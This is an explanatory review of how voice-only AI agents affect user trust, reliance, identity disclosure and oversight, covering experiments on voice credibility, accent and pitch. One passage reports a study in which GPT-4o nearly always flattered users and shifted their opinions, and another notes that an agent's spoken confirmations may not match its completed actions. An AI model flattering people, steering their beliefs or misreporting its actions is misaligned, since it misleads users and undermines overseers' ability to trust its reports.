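# How voice-only interfaces change user trust, disclosure and oversight of AI

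## What a voice-only interface is and what is lost without a screen

A voice-only interface lets a person use a computer system by speaking and listening, without a screen. The most familiar example is a phone call to an automated service. Another is a smart speaker without a screen, such as the basic Amazon Echo. A voice agent is a voice-only system that holds a conversation and may also carry out tasks, such as booking an appointment or opening an insurance claim. With a voice-only interface, people may believe a pleasant voice more than its accuracy warrants, and there are few places to put the labels, sources and warnings that a web page carries.

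Phone systems have used automated voices for decades. Interactive voice response (IVR) systems play recorded prompts and accept key presses or short replies ("for billing, press two"). Callers hear only sentences that a person wrote and approved in advance. Smart speakers, which reached the market in the 2010s, accept requests in ordinary speech, though people mostly use them for simple tasks such as checking the weather or playing music. The voice agents of 2026 are built around a large language model, which composes new sentences on the spot, so usually nobody has read an answer before the caller hears it. OpenAI alone now sells developers three ways to build one: a chain of separate programs, a single model that works directly with audio (through its Realtime API), and GPT-Live, which can listen and talk at the same time.

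### One question, two designs

Suppose a caller rings a home insurer and asks, "Does my policy cover a burst pipe?"

In the older design, a chain of programs handles the question. Speech recognition turns the sound into text. Speech varies so much between speakers that the software rarely finds an exact match, so it ranks several guesses by probability (Schneider, 2022, *Voice Assistants are Social Actors*). In the smart speakers Schneider describes, separate modules then worked out what the user wanted, chose an action and worded a response. A language model now does all of that, looking up the policy if it has access, and text-to-speech (TTS) software reads its reply aloud.

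The stages pass only text to one another, and a firm can keep that text. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, recommends the chain for this reason. The firm can store the transcript, run policy checks, and generate speech only once it has an approved answer. But the first step normally removes the caller's tone, so a householder standing in two inches of water and one comparing policies produce the same seven-word transcript.

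The newer design is a speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio directly. It also keeps track of the conversation and can call other programs, such as the insurer's database. OpenAI recommends it for conversations that should feel immediate and let the caller interrupt. But the model answers without first turning the question into text. A firm can still get a transcript of the caller, but a different model produces it, so it may not match what the voice model heard. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives an example in which the transcript read "I had otoo accident" while the voice model correctly replied about an auto accident. The opposite error would be more serious, because the firm could have a clean transcript of a question that the voice model had misheard.

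OpenAI's remedy is to ask the voice model itself for a transcript in a second request. This costs three to five times as much as the ordinary transcript if the model processes only the caller's latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it processes the whole conversation. It should reduce mismatches, but the second request uses different instructions, and its transcript is not a record of how the model interpreted the question the first time. If the insurer and the householder later disagree about what either of them heard, the recording is better evidence than any transcript.

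GPT-Live falls between the two designs. One model does the talking and passes the reasoning to a separate backend, which can be the text system that the firm already runs. There may therefore be a good written record of the policy lookup, but the live model produces the speech. OpenAI tells developers to verify that spoken confirmations match completed actions, which implies that the two can differ.

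A model that takes in sound may not respond to how the caller sounds. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with chains that used the same underlying language model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its matched chain, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently. In background noise, the chains did better. The speech models retained information about tone of voice internally but did not use it, which the paper attributes to training objectives rather than architecture. Newer commercial models may well do better, but a designer who wants the agent to slow down for a frightened caller still has to test whether it does.

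### What goes missing and what a voice adds

If the householder had typed the question on the insurer's website, a label reading "AI assistant" could have stayed in view. The answer could have included a link to the relevant clause of the policy. The householder could have skimmed down to the word "excluded", reread the sentence about slow leaks, and opened a second source in another window to compare the two answers.

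None of this is available on the phone. In *Disclosure by Design*, a study led from the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) write, "The voice becomes the entire interaction surface." A spoken preamble ("You are speaking with an automated system") can replace the label, but it lasts only two seconds. A web address read aloud is close to useless. The caller can't skim, because speech arrives at the speaker's pace. The caller can ask to hear the answer again, but a language model may word it differently the second time and leave out the qualification about slow leaks. To compare two answers, the caller has to remember the first while listening to the second.

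These losses matter more because people ask voice-only devices about their health. The review *Smart Speakers for Health and Well-Being of Older Adults* describes a study in which older people who seldom used other technology often used the speaker to find health information online. The study raised concerns about the credibility of such answers, particularly from voice-only interfaces.

A voice adds qualities that text lacks, including prosody (pitch, loudness, speed, rhythm and pauses) and an apparent age, sex, accent and mood. The machine has none of these qualities of its own, so the developer selects them or accepts a default. OpenAI's sample phone agent for an insurer, for example, has a preset voice, "marin", and an instruction to be "calm, professional, and empathetic". In their summary of the research, Gausen and colleagues report that people automatically process intonation, accent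 and emotional inflection as signals of identity and social intent, and that synthetic speech gives a stronger impression of a person than text does, even to users who know it is artificial. The caller therefore has more reason to feel that somebody is giving the answer, while having fewer ways to check it without a screen.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of disclosure

In everyday speech, "trust" covers both what people feel about a system and what they do with its advice, but research on AI advice separates the two. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers on the subject and treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. Trust is the belief that one can depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is acting on what the system says. A householder who tells the plumber to start work because the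 voice agent said the policy would pay has relied on the agent, whatever rating they would give it in a survey. Trust and reliance can differ, since a caller who thinks little of the agent may follow its answer because the office is closed until Monday, while one who rates it highly may still ring a human to be safe.

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people typically over-rely without intending to offload responsibility.

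*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, uses two rates: how often people accept correct output, and how often they catch incorrect output. An invented example shows why both are necessary. Suppose the insurer's agent answers 100 callers and gets 80 answers right. If every caller accepts the answer, the rates are 100% and 0%. Now suppose a change to the agent's wording makes callers warier, so they accept 72 of the 80 correct answers and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The rates become 90% and 50%. Total acceptance has dropped from 100 to 82, which a firm might well see as failure. But half as many people now act on a wrong answer, while eight doubt a correct one. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how much harm a mistake does.

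Calibration is the match between confidence and how often the system is right. The confidence can be the system's or the listener's. A system is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it marks as 80% certain are correct. For the listener, the standard definition, quoted in *From Process to Evidence*, is "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities". A well-calibrated caller would expect the insurer's agent to be wrong about one time in five, and ideally would also know where, since an agent may be dependable on opening hours and poor on exclusions. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that the idea began with operators of industrial machinery. It adds that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in much the same way, by varying how trustworthy a tool is and observing how far people rely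 on it. A study that reports "calibrated trust" may therefore have measured only behaviour.

"Disclosure" is also ambiguous. It can mean telling a person that they are dealing with an AI (identity disclosure) or a person revealing information about themselves (self-disclosure). In OpenAI's script for a sample insurance agent, the suggested greeting gives the assistant's name but does not mention that it is an AI. The agent then asks for the caller's full legal name, policy number, phone number and the details of the accident. Gausen and colleagues warn that users who do not know they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information inappropriately.

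### Computers as social actors

Much of the thinking about how people respond to artificial voices goes back to Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues. In the 1990s they argued that people apply social rules to computers that show human cues, an idea now known as "computers are social actors". Their best-known experiment, from 1994, relied on the fact that people judge someone's performance more kindly to that person's face than to a third party. Students were tutored by a desktop computer, which then praised its own teaching. It had no face or voice and referred to itself as "this computer", but the students were still polite to it. Ten students who rated it on the same machine gave it an average score of 5.6, while ten others who rated it on an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5.

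They did not think it was a person, and all of them used computers daily. Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves held that the reaction is automatic. They argued that for nearly all of human history only living creatures, mostly other humans, gave rich social signals, so the brain has had no time to develop a separate response to machines. The reaction therefore differs from anthropomorphism, which they defined as a conscious belief that the thing has human qualities. Telling callers that the speaker is an AI corrects a mistaken belief, but if Nass and Reeves were right, the social response never depended on that belief.

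Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people and found no effect, with an average of 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. This is a serious result, given that the original comparison rested on 20 students, but it does not transfer easily to voice because the experiment deliberately excluded every audio cue. Heyselaar also allows that people today may assume all computers share data over the internet, in which case they might have been polite to both machines.

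The effect seems to return with smart speakers. Schneider ran four laboratory experiments with 407 participants in total. In the first, an Amazon Echo asked 100 students about university life and then asked them to rate the speaker aloud. They rated it higher when answering it directly than they did afterwards in a questionnaire on a separate computer. This comparison is weaker than the one Nass used, because everyone answered the speaker first and the questionnaire second, and only the first rating was spoken. Half the students had never used a voice assistant, so novelty could also explain the result. The later experiments are stronger evidence because Schneider also recorded what participants did. They were more helpful to a speaker that had been on their team, or that had helped them earlier.

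The stereotypes people bring to a voice are less stable. Nass and his colleagues reported in 1997 that listeners credited a male-voiced computer with knowing more about technology and a female-voiced one with knowing more about love. In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (2024), Jones and Zellou tried a similar test on 85 American students with modern synthetic voices. The voice's gender made no difference, but students rated voices with a Spanish accent as less competent, less knowledgeable and less helpful, although they remembered the facts just as well. Schneider, by contrast, found gender stereotypes both in ratings and in how far people conformed to the speaker's answers.

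Some researchers now hold that people apply to machines the habits they have learned from dealing with media, not only the habits they use with one another. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* adopts this view and predicts that people will still respond socially to language models, because the models are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer could. In *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, roughly half of the adults and half of the children answered "somewhat" or "yes" when asked whether Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, seems like a real person. One user's view may also change. Another study in the review of older adults found that they switched between treating a voice assistant as human-like and as an object, depending on the kind of exchange, the place, the moment and how much they wanted company.

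## Testing whether a voice makes people trust an AI too much

Experiments on how a voice affects trust usually present the same answers to some people as text and to others as speech, then compare their reactions. If people are assigned at random, a difference between the groups should come from the delivery. Most of these experiments measure only how accurate or credible an answer seems. Fewer include wrong answers, which are needed to tell whether the extra trust was a mistake, and fewer still record what people do with the advice.

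### Adding a voice to written answers

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults, aged 18 to 90, put 20 questions to a mock-up of a chatbot. Participants clicked a button to ask each prewritten question, and a prewritten answer appeared in a speech bubble about two seconds later. The questions covered medication, health, careers, travel and cooking, from the dose of an antibiotic to the size of a dash of salt. Half the participants only read the answers, while the other half also heard a synthetic female voice speak them. The researchers also varied whether the answers opened with "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", which made four groups of about 540 people.

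After each answer, participants rated how accurate it was and how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and said whether they would check it with other sources. At the end, they rated the system's overall trustworthiness and scored it on five scales meant to measure how humanlike it seemed, with a maximum total of 25.

Speech raised the anthropomorphism score slightly, with a reported coefficient of 0.36. If the researchers used the usual form of their coding scheme, the difference between the groups is twice that, or about 0.7 points out of 25. That is roughly d = 0.17. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Speech also raised rated accuracy, with a coefficient of 0.10. Based on the model's other estimates, a typical participant's chance of calling an answer "completely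 accurate" rose from about 33% to about 38%.

The evidence for the accuracy effect is probably weaker than it looks. Its published standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, is 0.004. The standard errors for risk and checking, from the same participants and design, were 0.03 and 0.04, and a mismatch like that often indicates a problem fitting the model. The spread between participants implies a standard error of about 0.035. With that value, the effect would still be statistically significant, but a little under three standard errors from zero instead of 23.

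The effect on accuracy was somewhat larger for health and about half as large for medication. Participants were already warier of medication answers, rating them less accurate, riskier and more in need of checking. The effect was also slightly smaller for careers, but that difference might not be statistically significant given the larger standard errors.

Speech made no detectable difference on three other measures: how trustworthy participants rated the system overall, how much risk they saw in relying on it, and how inclined they were to say they would check its answers. Having the system say "I" had no overall effect either, although it made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate.

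Speech raised the system's anthropomorphism score but not its trustworthiness rating, so these results don't support the idea that a voice earns trust by making a system seem human. Participants who gave the system a high anthropomorphism score also tended to call it trustworthy, but that may be partly because one of the five anthropomorphism scales ran from "incompetent" to "competent", which comes close to measuring trust itself.

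For someone designing a phone agent, the main limitation is that no group was voice-only. Everyone who heard an answer could also read, skim and reread it, so the experiment shows the effect of adding a voice to text, but not of removing the text. Cohn and colleagues also didn't plant errors to compare how people rated right and wrong answers, so a higher accuracy rating could have been a better or a worse judgement.

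### Hearing an answer without seeing it

In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz (2023) report two online experiments in Germany, in which 399 and 398 people judged answers from a new product called "Yoursearch". For some, it was a search engine that displayed a short text, while for the others it was a smart speaker that played a recording of the same text in the voice of Amazon's Alexa. Each person got six answers, three of which contained false information. One of these gave wrong advice on what to do when meeting a wolf, such as feeding it.

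Listeners found the answers more credible than readers did. On a seven-point scale, listeners' ratings averaged 5.66 and readers' 5.44 in the first experiment, and 5.75 and 5.54 in the second (d = 0.26 and 0.25). Most of the difference came from the wrong answers. False information lowered readers' ratings by 0.57 points in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second, but lowered listeners' ratings by only 0.36 and 0.31. The two groups' ratings of accurate answers did not differ significantly.

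This is the best evidence so far that a voice raises trust where trust is undeserved. But readers also trusted the false answers, rating them about 5.2 out of 7, and the voice added only roughly a third of a point. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, because ratings of accurate answers were already close to 6 and had less room to rise.

In the first experiment, listeners also rated the smart speaker as a whole more credible than readers rated the search engine (d = 0.31), and leaving out the source lowered ratings for answers on the screen but not for spoken answers. The second experiment confirmed neither difference, although listeners again rated answers without a source as highly as answers from a reputable one. The comparison was also between a "smart speaker" and a "search engine", so what participants already thought of such devices may have affected their ratings.

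*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) added a chatbot to the comparison. Across two experiments, 1,222 people saw a video of an Alexa device answering aloud, a screen recording of ChatGPT typing its answer, or a Wikipedia page. The information was the same in all three, and half the answers contained errors. The University of Tübingen's *Hearing or Reading* gives the example of an answer that listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis, then stated that about 80% of those affected do not have the typical symptoms. A listener without medical knowledge could notice this contradiction by remembering the previous sentence.

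In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones when they heard them than when they read them on the encyclopedia page. The comparison with chatbot readers matters more to a firm choosing between a phone line and a chat window, but its results were inconsistent. Listeners did worse than chatbot readers in the first experiment. In the second they did about equally well, because the chatbot readers also did worse than the encyclopedia readers. Anderl and colleagues conclude that listening and a conversational style each make errors harder to catch, which is plausible, though each experiment clearly showed only one of the two effects. Presentation also had less overall influence on credibility in the second experiment, explaining 3% of the otherwise unexplained variance, down from 11% in the first. Removing the brand names made no difference.

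Nobody has yet explained why people believe a voice more. Seeming human does not seem to be the reason, because the voice did not give participants a stronger sense of an intelligent being than the chatbot did. Participants also found the voice harder to follow and less enjoyable, but both were associated with lower credibility ratings, so they don't seem to explain the effect either. The most likely remaining explanation is that listeners cannot go back to an earlier sentence when the next one contradicts it. This is also a guess, because listeners did not report more or less mental effort than readers.

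Anderl and colleagues also asked people how trustworthy they found each kind of application in general. People rated the encyclopedia highest, with no significant difference between the voice agent and the chatbot. So the particular answers they found most credible came from a source they said they trusted less than the encyclopedia. A firm that asked customers how much they trusted its phone line, but not how credible they found particular answers, could easily conclude that they don't trust it too much.

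### From belief to action

None of these experiments required anyone to act on an answer. Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav came closer in *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice* (2019), where they asked 724 people to choose among three products in various categories after recommending one of them. Some people heard the recommendation, and others read it in type or in handwriting. The odds of following it were about three times as high for those who heard it as for those who read it in handwriting. Yet people judged the source of the handwriting to be more human, which again counts against the idea that a voice persuades because it resembles a person.

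*Not-so Easy Listening*, a study of shopping by voice, found that shoppers who heard their options chose the recommended item more often but also put off choosing more often. Because choosing a product rarely has a right answer, this is evidence of reliance but not of over-reliance. It may not even be evidence of trust. Comparing spoken options strains the memory, and shoppers can avoid that strain by either taking the recommendation or putting off the choice. A firm that counted only accepted recommendations would mistake some shoppers' difficulty comparing options for confidence in its agent.

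Experiments on advertising have produced conflicting results on whether voice is more persuasive than text. Voorveld and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, had 212 people interact with an agent that recommended a camera. A voice with intonation fitted to what the user already knew left people with a better opinion of the brand than text did, apparently because it seemed more human and personal. *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022), a preregistered experiment with 450 people, found that a text assistant seemed more human than a voice assistant, which improved people's opinion of the brand and their intention to buy. The voice also took more mental effort to process, which could make people more aware that someone was trying to persuade them.

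Voorveld and colleagues suggest that the quality of the synthetic speech may explain some of this disagreement. Designers still cannot assume that switching from text to voice will make an agent more persuasive. These studies also measured attitudes and intentions rather than actions such as a householder telling a plumber to start work.

### Live conversations with language models

Recordings leave out much of what makes a voice agent different, such as being able to interrupt it or ask what it meant. The newest studies let people talk to a language model, but so far they are either small or lack a text group for comparison.

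Tessitore and colleagues (2026) had participants complete story-based tasks with ChatGPT, through text or speech, and then answer a nine-item questionnaire about trust. Participants reported higher general trust in technological systems after using speech (d = 0.59, p = 0.019, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time). Ratings of perceived truthfulness, usefulness, ease of use and doubts about accuracy did not differ significantly. Tessitore and colleagues conclude that trust depends more on the quality of the system than on the channel.

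They may be right, but we can't tell from these figures. With nine independent questions and no real effect, there is a 37% chance that at least one will look significant. The question that did was also the least connected with what ChatGPT had just told people. A d of 0.59 with that p value implies only about 65 participants if they formed two equal groups. An experiment of that size would usually miss an effect as small as the one Gaiser and Utz found, so finding no difference in perceived truthfulness is weak evidence that there isn't one.

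*Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation* (Shi and Xue, 2026) examined trust calibration directly. In its pilot study, people who used voice to work with an AI on tasks with set rules produced significantly worse results. The mismatch between trust and performance was also wider with voice, but that difference was not statistically significant. Voice users prompted the AI in fragments and engaged less deliberately, so their worse results may be due as much to speaking to the AI as to listening to it.

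*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 616 participants. Most of them talked with GPT-4o about feminism for around ten minutes, using only speech. When the model was told to maintain that feminism had gone too far, or not far enough, opinions moved towards its side. They moved in a pro-feminist direction even when it had no assigned position. The control group recorded their own views and had no contact with the model. The experiment therefore shows that a voice agent can change minds, but it doesn't show whether voice does this better than text, and Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence on that comparison as sparse.

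The model also nearly always flattered people or softened its disagreement. This affected how people felt about the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved. So a caller's satisfaction is a poor guide to how much the agent influenced them.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) included both text and audio, and the AI persuaded people in each. But the audio group had only 24 people, who could read a transcript as they talked. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (2026) concludes that spoken explanations promote better-calibrated trust than written ones. Its users were simulated, so this is only a hypothesis about people.

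### When more trust is too much

Better experiments may confirm that people accept more of what an AI tells them when they hear it. That alone would not show that they trust it too much, because people who accept answers more readily also accept more of the right ones.

Suppose readers accept 85% of an AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, while listeners accept 92% and 65%. Listeners then reject fewer right answers than readers do (8% instead of 15%) but accept more wrong ones. Which group makes more mistakes per 100 answers depends on how often the AI is right.

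| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right 80% of the time: readers | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| System right 80% of the time: listeners | 6.4 | 13 | 19.4 |
| System right 50% of the time: readers | 7.5 | 25 | 32.5 |
| System right 50% of the time: listeners | 4 | 32.5 | 36.5 |

Listeners make fewer mistakes than readers with the better system, but more with the worse one. The voice reduces mistakes only when the system is right more than about 68% of the time. Because the voice has the same effect on people in both cases, measuring their trust can't show whether it does good or harm. The firm also has to know how often its agent is right, preferably for each kind of question.

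The totals count all mistakes equally, though they are seldom equally serious. When the system is right 80% of the time, the listeners accept three more wrong answers than the readers and reject 5.6 fewer right ones. If acting on a wrong answer is more than about 1.9 times as harmful as doubting a right one, the voice does more harm than good even at this accuracy. A householder with a burst pipe who doubts a right answer might have to make another phone call, while one who acts on a wrong answer might have to pay for a new floor.

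Real figures can follow the same pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested plainer and richer ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, though it did not compare voice with text. With the richer presentation, acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and acceptance of wrong advice rose from 56.2% to 64.6%. Total mistakes fell from about 38 per 100 to about 33 because participants accepted more advice overall and the AI was usually right, not because they had become better at judging the advice.

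Accepting answers too readily is a different problem from being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a warning that helps with one may not help with the other. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the two. Its measure of discernment, d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers after each rate is converted to a position on a normal curve. In the invented example, d′ is 1.04 for the readers and 1.02 for the listeners, so the listeners are nearly as discerning but accept answers more readily. The ratings that Gaiser and Utz collected suggest a worse problem, because listeners in their study distinguished less between true and false answers.

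The invented rates may also understate how often readers accept wrong answers. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, Wharton researchers reported in 2026 that people accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time. When the acceptance rate is already that high, a voice has less room to raise it.

### A test protocol

To test whether callers rely too much on its voice agent, the insurer could start by writing a right and a wrong answer to each of 20 real customer questions. The wrong answers should contain the kinds of error that the agent makes in practice, such as leaving out an exclusion. A few should contradict themselves, so that an attentive caller can catch them without knowing about insurance. For each question, half the participants should get the right answer and half the wrong one, as in the experiments by Anderl and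 colleagues. Otherwise the insurer could mistake a difficult question for a persuasive error. The insurer should fix the wording in advance, because a language model generating answers during the test might give readers and listeners different ones.

The researchers should then randomly assign each participant to one of four groups. The first hears the answers over the phone and has no screen. The second reads them in the insurer's chat window, which the phone line would replace. The third reads and hears them at once, like half the participants in the study by Cohn and colleagues. Comparing the third group with the second shows the effect of adding a voice, and comparing it with the first shows the effect of removing the text. The fourth group gets no advice, which shows how many people would have made the same decision without it.

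The main measurement should be what participants decide to do after each answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) took a similar approach with text, planting plausible misinformation in a chatbot's responses and measuring how much of it ended up in the work people handed in. The insurer could ask participants after each answer whether they would start the repair, pay for it themselves or wait until they had spoken to a person. Waiting should be counted separately, since listeners may put off a decision simply because the answer was hard to follow. The form should show the question but never the answer, so that the phone group stays voice-only.

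Participants should have something to lose. In a study that The Next Web describes, payment for correct answers raised the accuracy of people using a mostly wrong AI from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% people scored without it. Payment therefore makes the test more realistic without eliminating the problem. The insurer should not tell participants during the test which answers were right, because a real caller may not learn of an error until the claim fails. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who got such feedback could adjust their reliance to a model's accuracy within a few rounds, but it warns that feedback this clear may be rare in realistic settings.

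Ratings can still help explain participants' decisions. After each decision, participants can estimate the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the answer was right, which lets researchers check calibration directly. Questions about trust in the agent as a whole should come at the end. Participants should not give their ratings to the agent itself, because Schneider's participants rated a smart speaker higher when they answered it directly.

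The insurer would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size that Gaiser and Utz found. The participants should resemble the insurer's callers in age and hearing. Some should do another task while they listen, because smart speaker users often do, and Gaiser and Utz suspect that this makes people even less critical.

Before seeing any results, the insurer should write down what each kind of mistake costs and how large an increase it would tolerate. It can then combine each group's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers with the agent's real accuracy to calculate the cost of mistakes per 100 calls. Next, it should run a smaller second round with the live agent, letting callers interrupt and ask questions, and have staff score what the agent said from the recordings. If the phone group's mistakes cost more than the readers' in both rounds,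 callers are trusting this agent too much, even if they give it modest ratings.

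## Choosing how the voice sounds

A firm that sets up a phone agent can choose from dozens of synthetic voices and make most of them faster, deeper or livelier. The insurer could give its answer about burst pipes briskly in a bright southern English voice, or slowly in a deep northern one. Researchers test the effect of these choices by keeping the words the same and varying the sound.

### Pitch, speed, loudness and intonation

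*How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, 2025), the first systematic review of the subject, covers 24 studies, 14 of human speakers and ten of artificial agents. Twenty-one examined pitch, or how high or low a voice sounds. Men typically speak at about 100 to 120 hertz (Hz) and women at 200 to 240. The review calls the findings on pitch inconclusive. Among the studies of human speakers, four found that listeners trusted lower voices more, two found that they trusted higher voices more, and four found no significant effect. In another, listeners trusted a low male voice when the words were kind and a high one when they were hostile.

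The studies of agents look more consistent, because six of the ten favoured a higher or more varied pitch. But two of the ten measured the listener's pitch, not the agent's, and several others changed the agent's speed or loudness along with its pitch. Two experiments, with 47 and 234 participants, varied an agent's average pitch without also changing its speed or loudness, and neither found a significant effect on trust.

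Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues argue that context explains much of the conflict, since a low voice conveys authority in a political speech, while a higher one makes a greeting sound friendly. This is plausible, but they sorted the studies into seven contexts after reading them, and some contexts contain only one or two studies. In a newer experiment by O'Connor, described in PsyPost's *voice pitch influences who we trust with money*, 118 students decided whether to trust 48 speakers with money. They consistently preferred the higher-pitched versions of the voices, whether the risk was low or high. The speakers said only "hello" or a vowel, so the result may not apply to longer speech, such as explaining an insurance policy.

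Two experiments with on-screen agents gave opposite answers about speed and loudness. In a customer service setting, 202 people found an agent more trustworthy when it spoke faster, louder and at a higher pitch. In a telehealth setting, 165 people preferred the slower and quieter of two voices, which spoke at 184 words per minute instead of 216. Each experiment changed several features at once, so the results don't show which ones mattered. The review nevertheless recommends a brisk, loud voice for billing disputes and a gentle one for medical advice. It is hard to know which recommendation applies to someone calling an insurer about a flooded home, who needs a quick resolution and is also upset.

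The findings on intonation, the rise and fall of pitch within a sentence, conflict less. In one study, 500 listeners trusted a "hello" more when its pitch was high at the start and end and lower in the middle. More varied intonation also did better in small experiments with agents. A monotone is therefore probably a disadvantage, though reactions to a single word are a poor guide to how people would judge a minute-long answer about exclusions.

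### What people say and what they stake

Most of the studies in the review asked listeners to rate voices. In *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours*, Knight, Lavan and colleagues (2021) checked whether such ratings predict what people do. They recorded one man speaking short phrases cheerfully (at an average pitch of 160 Hz) and neutrally (117 Hz). Among listeners who heard only one version, the cheerful voice averaged 5.29 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the neutral one 4.17, about one standard deviation apart.

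Another 80 people then played an investment game with a computer program that used one of the two voices. In each round, the player received some money and chose how much to give the program. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the program returned more or less of it depending on whether it was set to be generous or mean. Over 20 rounds, players invested much more with the generous program, but the voice had no detectable effect. With the generous program, they invested an average of 7.68 units out of 10 when the voice was cheerful and 7.61 when it was neutral. With the mean program, the averages were 4.00 and 4.46.

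The experiment doesn't rule out a small effect on first impressions. In the first round, before the partner had done anything, participants invested 6.15 units with the cheerful voice and 5.70 with the neutral one, a difference too small to confirm or rule out with 80 people. The phrases were also very short, such as "Get ready, it's me." Knight and colleagues note that in earlier games, where voices did affect investments, the partner said things like "I will return more money from this moment, this is a promise." A voice may increase trust only by making a spoken claim more convincing.

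### Accent

*Trust in artificial voices* (Torre, Goslin and colleagues, 2018) reports three of those earlier games. In two of them, a computer partner spoke with either a standard southern English accent or a regional one that British people tend to trust less. Players had £8 to invest in each of 20 rounds and heard a new sentence from the partner before each decision.

In both games, people invested more with a generous partner if it had the standard accent, but more with a mean partner if it had the regional one. Torre and colleagues suggest that players punished a partner more for cheating them if it had sounded trustworthy. If callers did the same, a reassuring voice would be fairly safe, because their trust would fall quickly once the agent made mistakes.

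But *The irrepressible influence of vocal stereotypes on trust* (Torre, White and colleagues, 2023), which tested 83 players with four accents, each spoken by three women, found that the standard accent attracted more money overall (£4.55 a round, against £4.14 to £4.26 for the others). Its advantage did not shrink significantly over 20 rounds. When the partner was mean, the standard accent did better than the Birmingham one, the reverse of the earlier result.

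| Average investment out of £8 | Generous, standard accent | Generous, regional accent | Mean, standard accent | Mean, regional accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torre and colleagues, 2018: Liverpool | 6.34 | 5.30 | 2.14 | 3.06 |
| Torre and colleagues, 2018: Birmingham | 5.81 | 5.46 | 3.05 | 3.56 |
| Torre and colleagues, 2023: Birmingham | 6.29 | 6.29 | 2.72 | 2.09 |

The Liverpool game is the weakest evidence of the three because it used only one man for each accent, so it could not separate the effect of the accent from the effect of the speaker. The two Birmingham results are harder to reconcile. A cautious designer should assume that a trusted accent can lead people to keep trusting a speaker who no longer deserves it.

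The effect is modest. In 2023 the standard accent was worth about 36p a round, while generous behaviour was worth £3.74. Players saw the result of every investment immediately, whereas a householder may not learn for months that the agent was wrong about slow leaks. With so little evidence about the agent's behaviour, the householder may be swayed more by its voice.

The 2023 experiment also shows that one speaker can distort advice about voices. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues cite an earlier conference paper, apparently on the same 83 players and 12 speakers, as evidence that faster speech builds trust in financial services. For the 2023 article, Torre and colleagues repeated the analysis without one Birmingham woman who spoke much more slowly and at a lower pitch than the rest. This changed the results for pitch and speed, and they concluded that relatively slow speech increases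 trust.

An accent can influence people without changing the quality of the information, as with Jones and Zellou's Spanish-accented tutor. In an experiment described in the acoustics review, listeners preferred agents with their own accent, whether or not those agents had more expertise.

### How human the voice sounds

Kühne, Fischer and Zhou (2020), in *The Human Takes It All*, had 95 adults listen to a woman and two synthetic female voices, one from IBM's Watson and one from a robot called Sophia. The listeners rated the woman's voice 5.8 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the synthetic voices 3.3. They also rated the synthetic speakers as eerier (3.8 against 1.9). One participant said Watson's intonation was like "someone reading something that they don't really understand."

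Kühne and colleagues found that the more human a synthetic voice sounded to a participant, the less eerie its speaker seemed. They had expected an "uncanny valley", in which a voice becomes unsettling when it sounds almost human. But participants rated the two voices only 2.7 and 3.0 out of 7 for human-likeness, so the study could not test the range where the uncanny valley is supposed to occur. A 2026 voice agent is much more likely to be in that range.

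A good synthetic voice can already do about as well as a recording of a person in some settings. In *Voice and Choice*, Maxim, Cooks and colleagues (2025) tested this with Black American adults aged 45 to 74 who were overdue for colorectal cancer screening. An animated health assistant explained the risks and a home test for about six and a half minutes. One group heard a recording of a man. Another heard a synthetic voice, chosen from 37 candidates as the closest to his in pitch, speed and pitch variation. A third heard the same synthetic voice made 10% faster and 20% lower, with a falling pitch, to sound like an expert.

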